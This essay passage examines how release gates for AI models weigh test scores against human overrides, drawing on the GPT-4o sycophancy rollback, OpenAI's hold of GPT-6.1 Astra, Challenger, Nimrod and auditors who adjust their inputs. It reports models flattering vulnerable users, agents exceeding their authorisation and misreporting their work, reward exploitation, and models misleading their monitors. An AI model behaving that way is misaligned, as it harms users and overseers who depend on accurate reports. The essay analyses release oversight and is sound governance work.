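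That comparison was a little unfair to the committee. It used the committee's ratings of only 23 students, all of whom the committee had admitted, so the ratings probably varied too little to correlate strongly with anything. But Dawes lists other comparisons in which the judges had no part in selecting the people they judged, and the pattern is the same. The figures are correlations with actual outcomes.

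| Forecast | Average judge | Formula imitating the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, by clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings, by Oregon's committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

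Researchers imitated each judge by fitting a formula to the judge's own forecasts. The formula did better than the judge in every row of the table, probably because it applied the judge's policy the same way each time. Even formulas with random weights beat the judges. For these, Dawes and a colleague fixed only the direction of each factor, so that better grades always counted in a student's favour, and chose the size of each weight at random.

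Dawes argues that experts are good at choosing what to look at but poor at combining the information. He cites a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, in which doctors examined tissue samples, recorded several features and then rated overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the recorded features did.

This suggests that the insurer's managers could agree on the qualities that matter before anyone argues about a particular version of the assistant. Researchers took this approach in Denver in 1974, when the police wanted a new bullet and the two sides each argued for a particular one. The researchers asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on those qualities, and weighted the qualities equally. They found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the old one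 and was less likely to injure them seriously, and the city adopted it.

Dawes also found that the exact weights matter little across many cases. If two factors are unrelated, a formula that counts one of them double correlates at 0.80 with a formula that counts the other double. The weights can still matter for a release decision, which is about one model, because two formulas that rank most models similarly can disagree about a model close to a threshold. This is consistent with the earlier finding that equal weights would turn VERA's orange gauge green.

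A larger difference is that the psychologists could check their formulas against grades and diagnoses, while few release teams can show that systems with green scores later do less harm than systems with orange ones. Dawes recommended equal weights even when nobody can measure the outcome, provided people know which factors matter and in which direction. That is a good reason to combine the scores with a formula, but it doesn't show that the green band should start at 70 or that the scores cover everything that matters.

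### Managers who overruled a hiring test

A forecast made from a file is also easier to reduce to a formula than a decision about someone the manager has met. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. People hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer, which was useful in jobs where half of the workers who left did so within 99 days and the first few weeks were paid training.

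The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired someone while an applicant with a better colour went unhired, and then calculated:

exception rate = exceptions made / most exceptions possible

Suppose six green and four yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The manager has passed over five greens to hire the yellow applicant, which counts as five exceptions. If the manager had hired two yellows, each would have been chosen over six greens, for a maximum of twelve exceptions. The exception rate is therefore 5/12, or 42%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

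Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Each additional standard deviation in the exception rate, about ten percentage points, was associated with 6% to 7% shorter stays in the job. Hoffman and colleagues estimate that workers would stay about 15% longer at a firm whose managers were in the lowest tenth for exception rate than at one whose managers were in the highest tenth.

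The study did not randomly assign managers to make exceptions, and the researchers could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where every green applicant had said no. The result held, however, among groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs. Better-rated applicants whom the firm passed over at first but hired later also stayed 12% to 14% longer than red applicants from the same group hired as exceptions. Managers did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for more productive workers, because in the firms that recorded output per hour, more exceptions did not go with higher output.

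The study compares managers with each other, so it cannot show that a manager who makes few exceptions would do better by making none. The managers also had little chance to learn from their decisions, because they generally did not supervise the people they hired. The work was simple enough for a questionnaire to predict fairly well. The head of claims knows her customers much better than these managers knew their applicants, but that may also make her overconfident.

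### Judges who overruled an algorithm

In bail decisions, some judges who overruled an algorithm did better than it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, analysed 37,855 cases that came before 62 judges in a large American city. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases, detaining 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and releasing 54% of those it recommended detaining.

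A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one even if she is no better at spotting risk, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants. The researchers would compare them with the 80 the algorithm ranks as safest, and perhaps 70 people would be in both groups. Court records show how the judge's 80 behaved, but they have no outcomes for the ten people she detained whom the algorithm would have released. Because cases reached the judges more or less at random, more lenient judges had released similar defendants, and the researchers used those defendants' outcomes to estimate the missing ones.

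On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ten per cent of the judges beat the algorithm, and the rest did worse. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better to choose their overrides at random.

The better judges differed from the weaker ones in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Both groups overrode it about equally often and had similar amounts of experience. In a survey, the better judges reported giving more weight to things such as mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges reported giving more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also overreacted to vivid cases. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points,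 while the better judges showed no such drop, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the research.

A release committee that makes a dozen major decisions a year cannot use results to work out which members override well and let only them do it. Angelova and colleagues had an average of about 610 cases per judge, and their estimates for individual judges were still mostly too imprecise to identify who overrode well. The committee will have to judge an override by the reasons behind it.

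Release teams are missing the same kind of outcomes as the courts, and they lack the random assignment that helped the researchers. But for everyday products, a company can recover some of those outcomes. The insurer could have a held version draft an answer to every real question for a week, show customers only the old version's answers, and have staff compare the two. It would then know whether the hold was worthwhile, at least for faults that show up in a single answer.

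Comparing judges at the same release rate also separates disagreements about the threshold from disagreements about the forecast. If the head of claims holds back a version because she thinks a 2% error rate is too high, she accepts the test result but wants a stricter threshold, which the company should decide once for all releases. If she holds it back because she thinks the true error rate is 6%, she is making a forecast, and the studies of hiring and bail are a reason to ask what she bases it on.

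### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the standard example of a justified override. A formula may predict from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. If you then learn that he has just broken his leg, you would be right to ignore the formula, because the injury will keep him at home and is too rare for anyone to have included it in the formula.

The broken-leg example works because the fact is easy to verify, clearly affects the outcome, and is missing from the formula. The head of claims has the same kind of fact if the insurer changed its flood cover on Monday and the stored test answers date from the previous week. The assistant's 98% for accuracy on flood claims then measures only how well its answers match the old policy. If she says instead that the assistant seems a bit glib, she may be right, but she has not yet offered a fact that others can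 check.

Meehl thought that overriding an aid rarely improves the decision, and people tend to overestimate how often it does. Dawes describes a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis that no known clinician had beaten. A veterans' hospital in Michigan stopped using it because it made obvious errors. The clinicians made errors too, but nobody kept a list of theirs. Dawes also warns that people remember the exceptions they got right, such as the student with a modest test score who went on to earn a doctorate. He suggests writing down forecasts in advance, so that the failures are as easy to recall as the successes.

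The example suggests that anyone who wants to override a release gate's result should have to name the fact behind the override, explain how a colleague could check it, and say which test should have caught it. This is more useful than asking for "business justification", which almost any reason would satisfy. It would also make use of experts' skill at noticing which factors matter, which Dawes thinks is what they do well. A reviewer who notices a missing factor has found something to add to the tests, so later releases should not need the same override.

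The insurer shouldn't make the requirement so strict that people keep quiet. Automation bias already makes reviewers slow to question a green result, and people sense some real problems before anyone can explain them.

### When a feeling is worth acting on

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied the quick and often excellent decisions of firefighters and nurses. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting a person's intuition. The situation must contain regular cues that indicate what will happen next, and the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Chess players and experienced nurses meet both conditions, but people who pick shares or make long-term political forecasts mostly don't. Kahneman and Klein also warned that a person's confidence in an intuition is a poor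 guide to whether it is right.

Release work partly meets these conditions. An experienced tester may have talked to dozens of versions of a model, and each reply gives her immediate feedback on how the model behaves. If she says that this version flatters her more than the last one, she is describing something she has just seen. Her sense of how the public will react is less reliable, because she learns their reaction only after a release, when many things besides the model's tone affect it.

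The conditions under which overriding helps are largely absent for catastrophic risks, because the decisions are rare and the feedback is slow. New training methods can also make a model's behavior in conversation a poor guide to what it does when it works alone. A senior leader's feeling that such a model is safe should therefore count for very little against a failed test. A feeling that it is unsafe is no more reliable, but it can justify a closer look even if it is probably wrong, because acting on it usually means only a delay and some more testing.

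### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to trust good test results or its testers' unease about an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations and newer data. One change added a reward during training for responses like those users had given a thumbs-up.

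OpenAI later concluded that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear. In this case, the model also encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the replies users reported. When one person said they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

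Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's stored test questions, including those about behaviour. The small share of users who received the new version in a trial seemed to like it. But some of the experienced staff who did the "vibe checks" said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

No test in the deployment process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages flattery. Researchers at the company were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release gate.

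OpenAI describes the choice as whether to hold back an update with positive results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update, mainly because users in the trial had responded well. The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night, staff reduced the problem by changing the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

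OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call". The research on formulas has little bearing on whether people should have overridden the test results, because in Dawes's comparisons the expert and the formula were given the same facts. OpenAI's testers had hours of conversation with the model that its tests had not captured, so they were more like the judges who knew something the algorithm didn't.

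The main mistake was probably to count all the good results against the testers' concern. A good result is evidence against a fault only if the fault would have made the result worse. Tests of mathematics and programming don't measure flattery. The user trial was even less help because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that had just become a reward in training, and a model that has learned to please people would be expected to do well in such a trial. Without those results, the evidence about the model's personality consisted of some behavioural tests that did not cover sycophancy and the impression of several experienced people that something had changed.

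The testers' feeling was still not a broken leg, because it was vague and they could not say how much harm would follow. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch without abandoning the update. It could have asked the testers which replies had bothered them, written a hundred similar questions and compared the old and new versions' answers. Someone who knew about the new reward might have suspected flattery within an afternoon. This is much easier to see now than it was then, when the update was one of many and the company expected its effects to be fairly subtle.

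OpenAI promised to formally consider problems with a model's behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, and to block launches on the basis of indirect measurements or qualitative signals even when user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy to the deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch. The new tests are the firmest of these commitments, because every model will then be checked for what the testers noticed. The commitment to block on qualitative signals doesn't specify how many testers must object, how strongly, or who decides that their objection is enough.

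Georgetown Law pointed out in July 2025 that the public did not know who had authorised the April update or what threshold it had needed to pass. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether someone overruled the testers after considering their comments, or whether the process had no way to take their feelings about the update into account.

### How often were the testers wrong?

People know about the testers' warning because the launch went badly. If testers had felt uneasy about an earlier update that turned out fine, nobody would have written about it. OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of earlier warnings or false alarms, so this one case can't show whether "hold when the testers feel uneasy" is a good rule.

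An invented example shows how much that missing number matters. Suppose 100 updates pass all their tests, five of them have a serious behavioural fault, and testers feel uneasy about three of those five. The table compares different rates at which testers also feel uneasy about good updates.

| Good updates that worry the testers | Warnings in total | Share of warnings that are right | Good updates delayed per fault caught |
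|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 39% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 22 | 14% | 6.3 |
| 50% | 51 | 6% | 15.8 |

In the last row, testers object to half of all updates, perhaps because they are used to the old version and notice any change. Cancelling every update they dislike would then be foolish, but spending two days finding out what bothers them might still be worthwhile, since 16 short delays could do less harm than one release like that of April 2025. A warning is therefore a much better reason to investigate an update than to cancel it.

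Even OpenAI's own records might not be enough to estimate precisely how often testers raise false alarms. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, which leaves four others if the April update was one of the five. Even if testers had raised no false alarms about those four, their false-alarm rate could still be as high as 53%, by the method used earlier for clean test runs. Smaller updates and versions that never reached the public would provide more cases. OpenAI would need each tester to record a view, even if it was "no concerns", before seeing the test results, and someone to check months later who was right.

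### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". The model also fell short in how it reported its work to users.

Both problems concern agents, models that carry out tasks with some independence. An agent that exceeds its scope might delete old files when the user asked it only to list them. One that reports badly might claim to have run a test it skipped, which would be deception, or leave out a step the user would have wanted to know about, which might only be carelessness. In the statement, Jain does not say which of these the company had found, or how often.

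Jain also pointed out that a model that gives up whenever it meets an obstacle will rarely exceed its authority, but users will find it lazy. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. If OpenAI had added up the scores, as Dawes recommends for choosing students, the improvement could have made up for the model's worse discipline. Setting a minimum score for each quality prevents this. Formulas that let strengths offset weaknesses suit ranking candidates, but are less suitable when a single weakness is enough to make a system unacceptable.

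Jain gave no score or threshold and did not say who decided, though "bar" and "didn't quite" suggest a near miss on something OpenAI had measured. The statement fits at least three accounts. The model may have failed a hard gate, in which case nobody had to exercise judgement on the day. It may have failed an advisory gate, and the leadership may have agreed to hold it. Or it may have passed its formal tests, and people may have held it anyway because of what they had seen it do. Only the last would be an override, and it would be the best evidence that OpenAI had kept its 2025 promise.

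CBS News notes that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face over the summer, and that a few days before the announcement the company had disclosed that its models had accessed information on two government websites. Reviewers with those incidents in mind may have held the new model to a stricter standard than the written rules required. That would differ from the weaker judges' reaction to an unrelated crime, because the incidents involved the same company's agents and the same kind of failure. But a committee can also overreact to relevant events, so the timing doesn't settle the matter.

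Outsiders also cannot tell whether the decision was right. The GPT-4o update reached hundreds of millions of people, who exposed the mistake within three days. Users had no chance to do the same with GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI cannot point to the accidents it prevented. OpenAI could make the decision easier to judge by publishing the threshold it set before testing, the model's result, and the name or role of whoever could waive the threshold. Outside researchers with access to the model could then check how often it exceeded its instructions, and whether it did so more often than the version OpenAI had already released.

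## How deadlines and desired answers shape what staff enter

When staff override a release gate, the difference between the gate's recommendation and their decision leaves a trace. They can get the same release without an override by changing what they enter. The software then applies its rule correctly and nobody breaks the procedure, but the team has chosen the result. Researchers who study auditors call this working backwards.

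### One rating, from a block to a pass

Suppose the insurer keeps a list of known faults in each version of its assistant. An engineer rates the severity and likelihood of each fault from 1 to 5, and the software multiplies the two ratings. Any score of 12 or more blocks the release.

| Known fault | Severity | Likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents terms of flood cover | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Replies slowly at busy times | 2 | 4 | 8 |
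| Writes clumsy French | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The first fault blocks the release on Thursday, and the launch is on Monday. The product manager points out that the company defines a 4 as "lasting financial loss" and a 3 as "a loss that staff can put right", and argues that if the assistant promises cover that a customer doesn't have, the insurer could pay the claim as goodwill. The engineer agrees and changes the 4 to a 3. The score drops to 9 and the version passes, although the assistant hasn't changed. Nobody has signed a waiver, and the head of claims sees a form with nothing blocked.

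The manager's argument has some merit, so this kind of change is hard to police. But nobody would have looked for an argument if the first score had been 9.

Seeking a second opinion only after a block can make a pass more likely, even if everyone is honest. Suppose a fault should be rated 4, which blocks release, but a careful person would choose 4 only 70% of the time and would otherwise choose 3, which allows it. With one rater, the fault passes 30% of the time. If the team asks a second person after a block, and a third after another block, the chance of a pass rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If the team instead asks three people from the start and goes with the majority, the chance is about 22%.

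### Auditors who adjusted their inputs

Auditors rarely check every item in a company's accounts, so they must decide how many to check. Kachelmeier and Messier (1990) studied this choice in *An Investigation of the Influence of a Nonstatistical Decision Aid on Auditor Sample Size Decisions*. Participants read about a small-appliance manufacturer and decided how many items in its supplies inventory to check.

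*Factors Influencing Working Backwards Among Auditors* (Farewell, 2001) describes three groups. One chose a sample size by intuition, and another used a decision aid from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The third supplied the ratings the aid needs without knowing how it would combine them, and the researchers did the calculation.

In the AICPA's 1999 version of the aid, the calculation is:

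sample size = (value of the account / tolerable misstatement) × assurance factor

Tolerable misstatement is the amount of error in the account that the auditors could accept. The assurance factor comes from a table and depends on two judgements, how risky the account is and how far the auditors can rely on their other checks. For an account whose risk is "slightly below maximum", the table gives these factors:

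| Reliance on other checks | Assurance factor | Sample size if the account is 22.5 times the tolerable misstatement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 61 |
| Little | 2.4 | 54 |
| Moderate | 2.0 | 45 |
| Substantial | 1.6 | 36 |

An auditor who changes "moderate" to "substantial" has a fifth fewer items to check, even though nothing about the client has changed. Two competent auditors could easily disagree about which word fits.

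Kachelmeier and Messier found that the third group's ratings produced significantly larger sample sizes than the ratings of auditors who used the aid themselves. Auditors who could see the resulting sample size probably adjusted their ratings until it looked right. *An Experimental Assessment of Recent Professional Developments in Nonstatistical Audit Sampling Guidance* (Messier, Kachelmeier and Jensen, 2001) found the same pattern among 149 experienced auditors who used the revised aid. A new worksheet for setting the tolerable misstatement made the sample sizes less variable, but auditors still worked backwards from the sample size they wanted.

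Because these two studies compared groups, their evidence about what individual auditors did is indirect. Farewell gave the same case to auditors at one international firm and used software to record everything they entered. In her main analysis, 21 of 70 auditors (30%) changed their inputs after seeing the sample size. The rate did not differ significantly between auditors who had used the aid in their own work (33%) and those new to it (25%), so familiarity with an aid doesn't seem to prevent the habit. Self-reports would have missed some changes, because twelve auditors whose changes the software had recorded said afterwards that they had been satisfied with the first sample size.

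Of the 21 auditors who changed their inputs and didn't claim to have been satisfied, eight ended up with a smaller sample, five with a larger one and eight with the same one, so they were not simply trying to save themselves work. Nobody in the experiment had a client waiting or a budget to meet, so they were probably moving towards the number their experience suggested. That can be sensible, since a strange result is a good reason to recheck the inputs. But if people adjust an aid's inputs until its output matches their own judgement, the aid can no longer correct that judgement, and the two count as only one safeguard.

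A rule meant to expose overrides may encourage auditors to work backwards from the sample size they want. Farewell reports that the accounting firm Grant Thornton required auditors to write a memo justifying any departure of ten or more items from the aid's recommended sample size. An auditor who wants 36 items when the aid recommends 50 can avoid the memo by adjusting a rating until the aid recommends 36.

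### Penalties, lawsuits and deadlines

Fear of the consequences also changes how auditors use an aid, but researchers disagree about whether it makes them rely on the aid more or less. In *The Effects of Decision Consequences on Auditors' Reliance on Decision Aids*, Boatsman, Moeckel and Pei (1997) had auditors use a computerised aid to judge the likelihood of management fraud and choose an audit plan. According to one later account, auditors tended to ignore the aid's recommendation when the researchers introduced penalties. But *The Effect of Time Pressure, Task Complexity and Litigation Risk* cites the same study as showing that auditors rely on aids more when an audit failure would be costlier.

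Two other experiments support the second view. Gomaa, Hunton and Rose (2008), in *The effects of control risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance*, found that 118 audit practitioners relied more on an aid's recommendations when there was a high risk of a lawsuit or of failures in the client's internal controls. *The Effect of Time Pressure, Task Complexity and Litigation Risk* found that reliance rose with each of the three pressures in its title.

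Auditors may be choosing whatever is easiest to defend. A jury can treat a decision aid as the firm's own standard and blame an auditor who departed from it, so an auditor worried about a lawsuit has a reason to follow it. If only one kind of error is penalized, an auditor might instead avoid that error whatever the aid recommends. A release manager faces a similarly uneven penalty, because everyone notices a late launch immediately but often notices a mistaken release only months later.

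Earlier studies cited in the same paper found that auditors under time pressure also narrowed the scope of their work, accepted lower-quality evidence and signed off too early. If release staff behave similarly, they will depend on the aid most when the evidence they enter is worst. This inference combines results from separate experiments, none of which measured both effects in the same people.

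People also accept weak evidence more easily when it supports the result they want. *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?* (2004) cites several well-known frauds and a review of the profession as signs that auditors sometimes rely too much on weak evidence that favours approving the accounts. This is another reason release staff may dispute red results more often than green ones.

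### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it.

NASA's release gate for every flight was the flight readiness review. Contractors certified that their hardware was ready, then managers at successive levels examined the problems found since the last flight and the reasons for flying despite them. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, traces how the O-rings repeatedly passed this review.

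The space shuttle's design did not allow for any damage to the O-rings, but engineers found erosion on one after the second flight, in 1981. They calculated how deep the erosion could go, compared this with tests in which more badly damaged rings had still held, and noted that each joint had a backup ring. They judged the risk acceptable. They then treated later damage within the accepted range as normal, and when worse damage appeared, they analysed and accepted that too. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, engineers and managers mostly believed what they wrote and followed NASA's rules in writing it.

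In 1985, after an O-ring in a shuttle booster burned through, NASA imposed a launch constraint that barred the shuttle from flying until someone resolved the problem or formally waived the constraint. The manager of the booster project waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last. The presidential commission that investigated the accident (1986) criticised NASA for having no system that made managers at all levels consider such constraints and waivers.

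The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the lowest joint temperature on any previous flight. The forecast was far colder. NASA managers challenged the advice, partly because one of the warmest flights had also had O-ring damage. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to confer, during which one of them told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then withdrew its objection.

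The choice of flights to compare made the evidence look weaker than it was. Among flights with damaged O-rings, temperature seemed to make little difference. The commission also counted the flights without damage:

| Temperature of the joint | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. That slightly overstates the evidence, because the commission drew the line between warm and cold after seeing the data. Still, the engineers had the temperature and damage data and did not combine them this way for the meeting.

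Vaughan's reading is disputed. She argued against the popular view that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. But Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers who opposed the launch, described the reversal as a management decision made over the engineers' objections. He also complained that NASA had made the engineers prove the launch was unsafe, when a readiness review normally required proof that it was safe. The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan's emphasis on culture left out the power managers used that night.

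Vaughan's account seems strongest for the years before the launch, when people had time to analyse each new problem and still accepted it. It is less convincing for the evening before the launch, when the engineers had stated their view and their managers changed the answer. The board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 found that NASA had come to accept damage from falling foam in a similar way. This supports her general idea, but the support is not fully independent because she contributed to the board's report.

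The two readings suggest different precautions for the insurer. If its staff slowly get used to a fault, they should see the fault's full history at each review. If a manager pressures an engineer to change a rating the night before a launch, that history won't help much, and the engineer needs the right to keep her own rating on the record.

### The Nimrod safety case

Staff can also start a safety case from the conclusion they want. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot duct. The Ministry of Defence's safety case for the Nimrod was supposed to identify such dangers. BAE Systems, an aerospace company, had prepared it, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser.

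*The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod aircraft, concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. It found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They wrote the safety case to document what they already believed.

As with the insurer's form, the safety case depended on the rating of a single hazard. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified" when it handed over its work. The ministry's Nimrod team then had to settle the open ones, and it rated the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct as "tolerable". QinetiQ supported the safety case without properly reading BAE's reports.

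Some engineers think safety cases encourage staff to favor the desired answer. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson warned that people told to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would rather they look for ways it could cause harm.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the argument itself should include a search for harm. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want authors to record every serious doubt about a claim and show how they resolved it, and want reviewers to look actively for further doubts. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but proposed shorter ones that concentrate on the main risks. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety.

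A plain checklist would not have helped people who had already decided that the Nimrod aircraft was safe, so the defenders have a point. But naming a challenger is not enough, since the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser. The challenger needs time to read the evidence and must be able to withhold approval without losing the next contract. The dissent report that OpenAI proposed in September 2026 meets part of this need, but its author is an employee of the company that wants to continue training.

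### Shorter testing at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, down from several months in the past. The report relied on eight unnamed people familiar with the company's testing. Some testers had less than a week for o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

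OpenAI answered that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. Former employees also criticised the practice of testing an earlier version of a model than the one released. OpenAI said the versions were basically identical.

Automation can certainly shorten some testing. The insurer's 4,000 stored questions might take a person months and a computer one night. But it saves less time when nobody yet knows what to ask. Suppose a dangerous behaviour comes to light on average once in 40 hours of expert testing, at a steady rate. The chance of finding it at least once in t hours is:

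1 − e^(−t/40)

Testers have about an 86% chance of finding the dangerous behaviour in 80 hours of testing, and about a 22% chance in ten hours. If they find nothing, they can truthfully write "no dangerous behaviour found" on the form in either case. A deadline that shortens testing can therefore make the result look better without anyone changing a rating. The insurer could prevent some of this confusion by printing the hours of testing next to the finding and having staff write "not tested" where they ran out of time.

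*AI research takes a backseat to profits*, a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles, described similar pressure across the industry in 2025. CNBC interviewed more than a dozen AI professionals, some of whom asked not to be named. Former employees of the large companies said that staff faced ever tighter timelines and felt they could not risk falling behind. Reports like these are good evidence that people felt rushed, but they can't show whether a longer test would have changed any particular release.

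### Staff doubts in November 2026

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether their companies' most advanced unreleased models could be released safely. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, Axios cited more than two dozen sources familiar with internal discussions. Some thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

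One of the employees' two main worries was that reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit the rewards for passing tests and get around restrictions. The other was that the most advanced models had reportedly hidden their reasoning or produced misleading explanations that would satisfy the people monitoring them. If that is right, pressure to pass affects the model's answers as well as the ratings staff give them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* quotes one researcher who told Axios that much smarter models would "be able to trick us successfully".

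Some employees feared that executives would put profit before safety and felt that their leaders didn't understand how severe the risks were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*.

In reply, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic answered that a model can still be dangerous when only employees use it, and that it might delay or withhold a release even at a cost to itself. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. Neither company denied in its reply that employees have such doubts. IBTimes UK notes that the report included no response from executives to the specific charge about profit.

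The employees' claims come from unnamed sources, and outsiders can't independently judge the scale of the danger because, as Inc. Russia points out, the characteristics of the unreleased models remain secret. Two dozen people are enough to show that the worry isn't one person's grievance, but not what share of employees agree. Both companies employ far more people than that, and worried employees have more reason than others to talk to a journalist.

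The public accounts don't show whether these employees had written the same doubts in their companies' own risk reports and reviews. Leaders who approve releases could weigh any doubts recorded there, but if employees told a reporter what they wouldn't put on an internal form, those leaders are getting too favourable a picture from the forms.

### Fixing the criteria before the results

The most obvious remedy is to decide what counts as a pass before anyone sees the result. The insurer would write down in March that promising customers cover they don't have is a 4, so that nobody could reopen the question on the Thursday before a launch. The written rule should include worked examples, because people can evidently disagree about what "lasting financial loss" means.

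Clear criteria are of limited help, because people can reinterpret the evidence instead of the criteria. In *The Ability of Professional Standards to Mitigate Aggressive Reporting*, Cuccia, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1995) found that when the standard for taking a position on a client's tax return was vague, tax professionals interpreted it in the client's favour. When the standard was precise, they judged the evidence to be stronger. At the insurer, the product manager who can no longer argue about severity may argue instead that the likelihood is 2.

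The auditors in Kachelmeier and Messier's third group rated the case without knowing how their ratings would be combined, so they could not work backward from a desired answer. The insurer could improve its process in a similar way by having raters submit their scores before the software shows any totals. Raters would soon learn a rule as simple as multiplying two numbers, but they would still commit to their scores before learning whether the release had failed.

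Raters still need a way to correct mistakes. The insurer could keep the first rating on record, allow changes with a written reason, and get two more opinions whenever a fault narrowly passes or is narrowly blocked. The majority of the three ratings would then decide.

Criteria written in advance can also be wrong, especially for a model with a capability nobody expected. They may even allow exceptions, as OpenAI's clause about less careful competitors does. A company should be free to change its criteria, but a change made after a failed test deserves more suspicion than one made before it, so the form should record the date of any change.

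### Logging waivers and changed inputs

A waiver log records who allowed a release to proceed with an unmet condition, why, and until when. It is mainly useful for spotting patterns. The head of claims signed a waiver because no native speaker had tried the assistant in French. Signing it once was reasonable, but if the log has the same waiver from her for each of the last four versions, the company has in effect dropped the condition without deciding to.

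NASA's managers had a formal process for waivers, which shows that having a process is not enough. The people who approve a release need to see how many times the company has waived each condition, preferably on the same page as the results. Waivers should also expire, so that somebody has to justify them again rather than copy the last form.

The Grant Thornton memo rule shows why the log must cover changed ratings as well as waivers. If staff have to explain overrides and waivers but not changed ratings, people who want a release will find it easiest to change a rating. Software can record each change with almost no extra work, as Farewell's did. An auditor at the insurer could then count how many ratings staff changed after seeing a block, and how many of those changes led to a pass.

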